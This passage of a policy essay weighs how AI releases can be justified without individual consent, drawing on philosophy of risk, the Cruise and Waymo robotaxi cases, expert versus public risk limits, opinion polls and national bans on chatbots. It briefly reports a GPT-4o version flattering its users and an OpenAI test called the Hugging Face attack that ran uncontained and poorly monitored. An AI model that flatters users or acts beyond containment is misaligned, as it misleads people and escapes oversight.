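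Even a careful reader would have learned little about a new model's faults. OpenAI could not have warned users how much the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would flatter them, because it had not measured this. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) makes the general point that the information a rational person would need to consent sometimes doesn't exist yet.

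Users do better on the other two tests. Most can choose another chatbot or none, unless an employer or school requires a particular one. They can also close their accounts, although the developer may already have changed the model they signed up for.

Accepting terms of service is a weak form of consent. It may be enough for familiar risks, such as a wrong fact in a draft, but it is hardly enough for dangers the developer itself doesn't understand. Users also can't consent on behalf of the people their AI agents might harm.

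### Paying people for the risk

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) defends strong individual rights but does not require consent for every risky act. Sometimes nobody can identify the victims in advance, or reaching them would cost more than the act is worth. Banning all such acts would sacrifice their benefits.

Nozick also rejected the opposite rule, that people may do anything as long as they compensate their victims. If a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. Other people will be afraid too, and those he never attacks will get nothing for their fear. A payment that only just makes up for the injury also leaves all the profit with the person who caused it, while a victim who could negotiate beforehand might get a share.

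For risky acts, Nozick set out three options:

1. Forbid the act, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
2. Allow it if the person responsible compensates those it actually harms.
3. Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

Paying everyone exposed to the risk would be fairer, but working out each person's risk and sending the money could be very expensive. Paying only the victims is simpler but works badly for deaths, because the money goes to the victim's estate. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to that payment while they were alive.

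Victims can also be impossible to identify. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. About five more people get cancer, but nobody can tell which five, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. If a chatbot made a common mental illness slightly more likely, its victims would be just as hard to find. The developer could be sure of compensating them only by paying everyone exposed.

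### Does a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun doesn't fire, so he suffers no harm. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, considers this wrong but thinks it doesn't infringe any claim the man has, meaning a right he holds against the other person.

Thomson's reason is that a right against all risk would have no sensible limit. Someone who throws a log onto a public road creates some risk for everyone who might trip over it, even a man in Hong Kong who could have changed his plans and travelled there. A right against only high risks would need a threshold, and it is unclear where to set it or which harm to count, since the log could cause a bruise or a broken neck.

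Thomson holds that a person who causes harm infringes the victim's claim even if nobody could have foreseen the accident. On this view, a developer that had taken every precaution would still have infringed the claims of anyone its model injured.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If you need your absent neighbour's medicine to save your life, you may take some, though you infringe a right and owe compensation. Driving past someone's house infringes a much smaller right, so a much smaller benefit can justify it. McCarthy adds that people should normally ask for consent first unless this would be too difficult.

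In one of McCarthy's examples, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. If only the larger individual risk infringed anyone's rights, the river would look like the better choice, although it brings 100,000 times as many expected deaths. The example is particularly relevant to AI because a developer with a worldwide product can spread its risks even more thinly.

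Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, replies that on McCarthy's view you infringe your neighbours' rights whenever you make toast, because the toaster might start a fatal fire. If wanting toast is enough to override that right, the right seems to offer little protection.

This dispute has a limited effect on release decisions, because Thomson and McCarthy agree that imposing a risk can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and that a good enough reason can justify it. They disagree about whether people who were put at risk but not hurt have a grievance of their own. That would matter if, for example, bystanders demanded compensation after a dangerous release that happened to go well.

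### A one-in-a-million risk to 300 million people

Suppose an AI system gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. That is about the average American's risk of dying in road traffic over three days, so each person has little to complain about beforehand. But on average 300 people will die, and if the risks are independent, at least one death is practically certain.

We can compare this with the benefits by valuing each prevented death at $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators do. The risk then costs each person $10, or $3 billion in total. Suppose 100 million of these people use the system and gain $50 each, while the other 200 million are bystanders and gain nothing. The total benefit is $5 billion, so simply adding up gains and losses favours release.

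Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, so one person's gain doesn't cancel another's risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

In his theory, contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon also considers people one at a time. On this view, as Suikkanen explains, an action is right if we could justify it to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after they know who gets hurt.

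Judging by outcomes means counting the full harm, however unlikely it was, as Zameska describes. Someone will die, and that person's objection is far stronger than any user's objection to losing $50. If the judgment is made beforehand, a bystander can object only to a risk valued at $10, while a ban would cost each user $40 after subtracting the user's own risk.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) presents a dilemma about how contractualists should judge risk. If they judge by outcomes, the risks of most public policies are hard to justify, but if they judge beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from the ordinary cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

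Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risky choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Imagine that a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it could still be the better choice for every child when the doctors give it. Frick thinks the doctors could therefore justify the choice to each child.

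Frick adds the safeguard that each step must be justifiable when someone takes it. You could not defend a dangerous medical experiment on an unwilling person by pointing out that a fair lottery had selected him. Similarly, if a developer learns after release that its model is especially dangerous to people with a certain illness, it can no longer defend the release by saying that everyone's risk is tiny.

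| Position | May the developer release the system? |
|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses | Yes, because $5 billion is more than $3 billion |
| Nozick's third option | Only if it compensates everyone exposed who has not agreed |
| McCarthy | Only if the benefit sufficiently outweighs 300 million small infringements |
| Hansson | No, unless the bystanders benefit too |
| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Yes, because a ban would cost a user more than release costs a bystander |
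| Contractualism, judged by outcomes | No, because $50 for a user can't outweigh a death |

Most of this disagreement disappears if the users or the developer pay the bystanders. Paying each bystander $15 would cost $3 billion and leave each of them $5 better off after allowing for the risk. If the users paid, each user would still be $10 better off. Only contractualists who judge by outcomes would clearly still object. But developers don't make such payments, and bystanders might not accept $15.

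Whether the 300 victims deserve compensation is a separate question. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge a risk only before its outcome is known can't explain why victims deserve it. Suikkanen would count both the harms that happen and the risks people live with, which seems closer to how most people think about accidents.

These calculations also assume that the one-in-a-million figure is right. Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. If there is a 1% chance that the true risk is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and the expected number of deaths rises from 300 to about 3,300.

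### Would a duty to get consent forbid ordinary life?

If everyone at risk had to agree beforehand, nobody could drive a car or use a toaster. Van de Poel adds that each person would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The rule therefore has to be something other than consent from every individual.

One possible justification is shared benefit. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because each would gain the same freedom. This argument works fairly well for drivers, who endanger one another. Nozick notes that it works less well for children who die before they can use that freedom. It works badly for AI, because a few companies impose risks on billions of people who impose nothing similar in return. Bystanders might still benefit in other ways, for example if AI leads to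 better medicine and that medicine reaches them.

Democratic approval is a more promising way to justify imposing risk. Thomson argues that throwing a log onto a road is wrong largely because the law forbids it. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for logs, throwing one there would be fine, even if someone chose to walk there every day. Similarly, a legislature could permit some AI risks and forbid others.

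A public body can also limit the total risk. Nozick observes that many acts, each with a risk too small to worry anyone, can together create a serious danger. If 1,000 AI systems each give you a one-in-a-million chance of death, your total risk is about one in 1,000. Each developer could truthfully say that its own system added almost no risk, so somebody has to consider all the systems together.

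But a majority may vote to put a risk on a minority. That makes compensation and other protections necessary even after a fair vote.

### Sixteen conditions for a social experiment

Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only when people use it. He adapts the rules for medical research on people into 16 conditions, which replace individual consent with collective approval and further safeguards.

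| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. 2. Monitor the risks while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. 4. Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Expand gradually. 6. Stay flexible and avoid dependence on the technology. 7. Don't weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
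| Do good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respect people's choices | 10. Inform the people affected. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let the people affected influence the experiment. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Be fair | 14. Protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Share risks and benefits fairly. 16. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it if that is impossible. |

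Van de Poel accepts that strong enough moral reasons can override these conditions, and that experience may show that some need changing.

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can meet the conditions on monitoring, stopping and gradual expansion, but one that publishes open weights can't stop the experiment, and bystanders can't withdraw from it. The Hugging Face attack violated several conditions. Nobody had told Hugging Face about the test, and OpenAI had neither contained it nor monitored it properly.

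### San Francisco's robotaxis

Driverless taxis illustrate the distinction between users and bystanders. Their passengers have accepted the company's terms, but the pedestrians and cyclists around them have not.

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected and wanted a slower expansion in stages. The fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. But the state had the power to decide, and the governor appoints the commissioners. One of those who voted yes had previously worked as a lawyer for Cruise.

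Some residents had already stopped the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a crude way to withdraw from the experiment.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the vote. The department accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety and said officials had not initially seen the part of the video that showed the dragging.

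A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

Waymo kept its permits. By early 2026 it was carrying paying passengers across the city and on nearby freeways, and had begun serving the airport. Its cars can still block streets, as many did when they stopped during a power cut in December 2025. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. But a 2024 bill to give cities more control over robotaxis failed.

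Waymo may have made bystanders safer. Its researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles in several cities up to January 2025 and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers. If that is right, pedestrians gain when a robotaxi replaces a human driver, which is the kind of personal advantage Hansson requires. The study can't show much about deaths, because human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance at the average US rate.

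Neither the state nor the city could have known this in August 2023. A city veto might have kept out a technology that protects pedestrians, but the state's approval also covered Cruise. The city's proposal to expand in stages was probably the best option, because it would have put fewer Cruise cars on the road while officials learned how the two companies differed. Van de Poel's fifth condition also supports it.

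The commissioners' approval had some democratic basis, because California's voters had elected the governor who appointed them. But the people most exposed to the cars lived in San Francisco, and their own officials had objected. Democratic approval also depends on honest information, which Cruise did not reliably provide.

### Harm that nobody can undo

California could take Cruise's cars off the road, and the injured woman could seek compensation from a company able to pay, but neither would be possible after a large enough AI catastrophe.

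Suppose the one-in-a-million risk came from a single disaster that would kill all 300 million people at once. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same as before. Contractualists who judge risks beforehand would find it hard to explain why this is worse than 300 separate deaths. But a society that loses 300 people can mourn them, correct the mistake and compensate their families. The Dutch nuclear regulator's rule, which requires much lower probabilities for larger accidents, reflects this difference better.

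Compensation after the disaster would be impossible. At $10 million per death, it would cost $3,000 trillion, several times the world's wealth, and few people would be left to receive it. Paying everyone $10 beforehand would cost only $3 billion. So for the worst risks, only Nozick's third option could work as compensation, though it would not cover anyone who refused the payment.

Democratic approval also becomes weaker, because Congress can speak for Americans but can't accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya or those born a century from now. Those people couldn't withdraw either. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, points out that the word "experiment" suggests people can stop or adjust the technology, or withdraw. Calling a release an experiment when it could cause irreversible harm worldwide therefore makes it sound safer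 than it is.

The best remaining justification is that release would lower the total risk to the same people, as a vaccine does during an epidemic. Anthropic similarly warns that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If this is true, even a bystander who gains nothing else has a reason to accept the risk. But the argument depends on how dangerous the rivals are and how much safer the developer is, and the developer has an interest in answers that favor release. Someone else should check those answers before the developer acts on behalf of people who never agreed.

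## Should experts or the public set the acceptable level of risk?

A legislature can accept a risk on behalf of people who never individually agreed to it, but someone still has to decide how large that risk may be. Engineers and regulators in other industries have been quantifying acceptable risk since the 1960s, with varying amounts of public input.

### How other industries chose their numbers

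In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk society already accepted. He compared deaths from various activities with their benefits in dollars and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous.

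Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data and got very different results. Doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. The involuntary curve rested on only three usable points, and even those were uncertain. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Accident statistics also show only what people have put up with, often without knowing the risk.

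Britain's numbers grew out of a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry.

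Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, about the rate in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as mining at the coal face. For members of the public it set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. HSE gave little argument for the factor of ten, and Starr's factor for involuntary risks had been 1,000. HSE considered a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, a company has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

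HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Parliament had discussed the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged it barely tolerable after improvements. HSE based a general rule on that decision. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated at more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

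The United States set its nuclear safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes choosing them as a "predominantly social and political task". But a committee of technical advisers proposed the first version in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and asked for public comments on a draft.

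Under the NRC's final goals of 1986, a nuclear plant should raise its neighbours' risks of dying in an accident and of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% each. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit for accidents was roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Many people in the industry had wanted 1%, but the NRC kept the 0.1% from its 1982 draft.

| Number | Who chose it? | What part did the public play? |
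|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risks can be 1,000 times higher | Starr | None, except through accident statistics |
| 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the British public | HSE officials | Comments and public inquiries |
| 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 | HSE, after ministers decided on Canvey Island | Parliament discussed the original case |
| 0.1% of the existing risk near a US nuclear plant | NRC commissioners, whom the president appoints | Workshops and comments |

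The public commented on some of these numbers but chose none of them. Even the popular "one in a million" standard has a rather casual origin. According to Econlib, an economics website, it came from the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was practically zero.

### The case for experts

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws and regulators to spend heavily on tiny risks. He cited a ten-year lawsuit over the last stage of cleaning up a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from politics,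 to set priorities across the whole government.

When people picture a frightening outcome, they give little thought to how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect". He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from their drinking water. A tenfold difference in the risk changed their answers by much less than tenfold, especially when he described the cancer vividly.

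A release decision can depend on such differences. In the running example, society should release the model if the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 100, so someone who hears both as "very unlikely" can't tell whether to release it. *Risk within reason* warns that even scientists may not appreciate how much more they gain by tackling a risk of 1 in 100,000 than one of 1 in 10 million.

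### The case for the public

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year. The students and League members also expected few deaths from nuclear power in an average year, but they considered other factors too, such as whether people could control the danger and whether it might kill a great many people at once. Almost 40 years later, the public's rankings had hardly changed.

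Experts' calculations also contain judgements about what matters. The NRC's advisers proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent an early death from a nuclear accident but only $1 million to prevent a later death from cancer. Many people dread cancer more than a sudden accident and might have chosen the reverse. The advisers also raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. Reactor physics gives no reason to choose 1.2 over 1 or 2. Slovic was a consultant to the committee, according to an NRC meeting record, so the advisers had at least heard this kind of objection.

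In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette describes two mistakes regulators can make. They can reject a harmless technology, which mainly hurts its producer, or accept a harmful one, which mainly hurts the public. She argues that when the evidence is uncertain, they should give priority to avoiding the second, and that the people at risk should have a say. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, asks who decided which question the experts should answer. A panel asked to measure how well a model can help build weapons, for example, may do that well but miss that the model flatters its users.

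Breyer and Sunstein mostly distrust the public's estimates of p, the chance of failure. Slovic and Shrader-Frechette mostly object to experts deciding how bad each kind of harm is and who should bear it, which are questions about H. Both sides can be right because their main objections concern different quantities.

### Can the public set the bar and experts apply it?

If both sides are right, the obvious compromise is for the public to choose the acceptable level of risk and for experts to judge whether a system meets it. This works only if the experts' estimates are reliable enough to compare with that level.

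The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar, then recalculated and found it was twice as likely. If Sequoyah's chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 a year, Watts Bar's would first have come out at about 1 in 1,500, far over the NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000, and then exactly at the guideline. The method of calculation would have mattered more than the level of risk the public chose to accept.

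This division of work also leaves the experts to make a value judgement about how to handle uncertainty. Suppose the public will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe from a new model. The experts' best estimate is 1 in 2,000, but they see a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The model passes if they use their best estimate but fails if they use the probability-weighted average of the two figures, which is about 1 in 700. The NRC's advisers specified in 1980 that their limits applied to averages. An AI risk limit would need a similar rule, and whoever sets the limit should write it.

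Such a bar would be hard to apply with AI companies' present methods, because their capability thresholds are weak indicators of how likely a model is to cause a given amount of harm. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, many companies also measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the public demanded that new models be no more dangerous than existing ones, small increases in risk could still add up across releases, as they can with medical devices.

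British practice suggests a better version of the compromise. HSE found that its numerical limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries do much better and partly because public concern often rules out a risk first. HSE may consider banning an activity that experts think they can control if society still rejects it through democratic processes. For example, British rules ban people under 18 from certain work with lead, and a public consultation confirmed that people were still worried about this work. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* likewise tells officials to involve the public alongside the technical analysis. The public can then respond to the experts' findings as well as set the limit beforehand.

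OpenAI accepted the principle in June 2026, when it proposed that democratic governments should set the rules for frontier AI. But Khan points out that the proposal left out the public consultation that normally comes before US regulators change binding rules. A government that simply approved a company's draft would not really be setting the acceptable level of risk, and the public can't comment on a framework that the White House keeps secret.

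### What people tell pollsters about AI

Most Americans want more outside control of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup also asked who should test AI systems, and 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. This suggests that most people don't want to judge the evidence themselves.

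The size of the majority depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Support for oversight ranged from 78% to 59% depending on how pollsters described it, and was lowest for testing the most capable models for national security. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 83% of Republicans. However, respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement, and the wording included no drawbacks. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI rules. The 59% figure, still a clear majority, is probably safer to rely on.

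People also want different rules for different uses. In a YouGov poll, 40% of respondents would allow public AI tools to give investment advice and 35% would not. Only 27% would allow them to provide medical information, even without a diagnosis, and 54% would not. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 Americans, 23% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% said not much or not at all.

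The answers to these questions count against the idea that the public will tolerate no risk, but they don't show how high a probability of harm people would accept. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

### How far do experts and the public disagree?

In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But the experts were about as likely as the public to worry that the government would regulate AI too little (56% and 58%).

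Many experts also take the worst risks seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Among other researchers, who were asked only about such disasters caused by losing control of AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the experts' answers depended on wording too.

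*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a national security survey by the Institute for Security + Technology, found that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, a 5% chance is about 1 in 500 a year. That is ten times the frequency HSE allows for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, and the AI catastrophe would kill at least 200,000 times as many.

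But the same risk would meet HSE's limit for individuals. Spread across the world's 8 billion people, that risk of 10 million deaths would give each person about a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying each year, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE wrote both rules for industrial sites, so neither applies directly to AI. Still, someone has to choose which kind of limit AI should meet, and knowing how language models work doesn't help with that choice.

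### Giving people time to think

Polls record quick answers, often to questions people have never considered. In a deliberative poll, organisers poll a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, and then poll them again. Citizens' assemblies are similar but usually write recommendations.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried a simpler kind of public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests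 of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The participants had decided how a chatbot should behave, but nobody asked them how often it could break their rules and still be fit for release.

No company has reported that any of the following public consultations changed whether or when it released a model. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to act like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. In 2024, the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents for recommendations on AI policy. In 2025, OpenAI compared its rules for model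 behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people in several countries, and changed some of the rules.

In a 1978 referendum, Austrians voted against switching on their country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, which was already complete. The vote against was 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. The chancellor had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people were probably voting on him rather than on the reactor. A vote on an AI model could easily turn into a vote on its maker or on the president.

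### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement called for a ban on developing such AI until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

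The statement gives scientists and the public each a veto over superintelligence. This guards against overly optimistic experts and a public that has heard only about the benefits. It also requires the decision before development begins, which makes sense if a superintelligent system could cause harm before its release. But neither condition for approval is precise enough to apply. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for oversight varied by 19 percentage points depending on how the question was framed, so a government could obtain or avoid "strong" public approval by choosing the wording.

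The institute's own poll of 2,000 US adults has a similar weakness. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who might accept good evidence of safety with people who would oppose development regardless. The finding that only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation is much clearer.

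Critics of letting the public decide can point to strange poll results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% were expressing unease rather than estimating a probability, or felt that nothing they did would matter. Either way, a regulator couldn't derive an acceptable level of risk from these answers.

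Public opinion also changes. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. This change may be a reasonable response to a year's experience, so it is a better reason to consult the public regularly than to leave them out. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could set the acceptable level of risk for two years, as the NRC did with its trial goals in 1983, and then review it.

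Future generations can't take part in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. The Japanese town of Yahaba tried a partial remedy in 2015, when it asked some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. Those residents gave more weight to difficult, long-term problems than residents who spoke for the present.

Foreigners at least exist and could vote, but nearly all of these polls questioned only Americans.

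## What happens when jurisdictions disagree about a release?

People outside the United States have almost no say in how Americans regulate AI, but their governments can refuse a system that the US government allows. Jurisdictions clash over releases in four main ways: a country may ban a system that others permit, a developer may keep a product out of a market with strict rules, a developer's home government may cut off users abroad, or a national government may try to override its own states.

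### Bans on foreign systems

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until it had addressed these objections. Since then, regulators in Italy and Southeast Asia have issued several similar bans.

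| Ban | Legal ground | Duration | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | Four weeks | Added privacy notices, a way to object to training, and an age check |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | No end date | Denied that EU law applied to it |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Online safety rules | Nearly two weeks | Promised more safeguards |
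| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Online safety rules | About three weeks | Gave a written commitment |

Italy's ChatGPT ban got results quickly, probably because OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and other EU regulators could have copied Italy. But search and traffic data suggested that many people had found tools to get round the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

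DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was much harder to influence. The Garante used the same power as before in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), this time without a time limit. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* attributes the decision to how little DeepSeek had revealed about its handling of data. According to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it.

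That was a weak legal argument, because EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, found that DeepSeek had no offices outside China, so Italy had little to seize if the company ignored a fine. DeepSeek did answer AGCM's own inquiry, which was about warning users that chatbots make things up. Such a warning costs a company much less than leaving a market, and AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek made commitments.

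DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Garante's order, so an Italian company could run R1 on its own computers without sending any data to China. That would remove much of the Garante's privacy concern, but a later ban on DeepSeek's service would not stop the company from using the model.

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block xAI's chatbot Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, the authorities said they would lift these measures once the companies complied with local law and strengthened their safeguards.

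Malaysia's regulator also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February but can suspend Grok again if it finds violations (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). By then X, the social network that hosts Grok, had stopped all users worldwide from using Grok's account on the network to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. British, European and Californian officials were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the Asian bans contributed to that change.

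None of these regulators yet had the power to approve or reject AI models as such, so they used the laws they had, which limited what they could ask for. The Garante could demand a privacy notice, but it could hardly have demanded evidence that a model would not break into a government portal.

### Products that developers withhold

A developer doesn't need a legal reason to stay out of a market. By May 2023, Google had launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries but not in the EU. It planned to launch there in June, but the Irish data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Bard arrived in July with more privacy controls. In this case, the stricter rules delayed access for Europeans by a couple of months and gave them some protection.

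In June 2024 Apple announced it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The delay had little to do with safety, though Apple argued that complying could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the decision as an admission that Apple wanted to avoid competition. The features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

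In September 2024, Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. Europeans could still use products that others built with the models, and nothing in the files prevented someone with a copy from running them. The licence therefore mainly restrained law-abiding European companies and researchers.

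A delayed release doesn't by itself show whether a rule is too strict. The developer may need time to fix a real fault, as Google apparently did, or it may hope that impatient customers will press their government to relax the rule.

### When the home government cuts off users abroad

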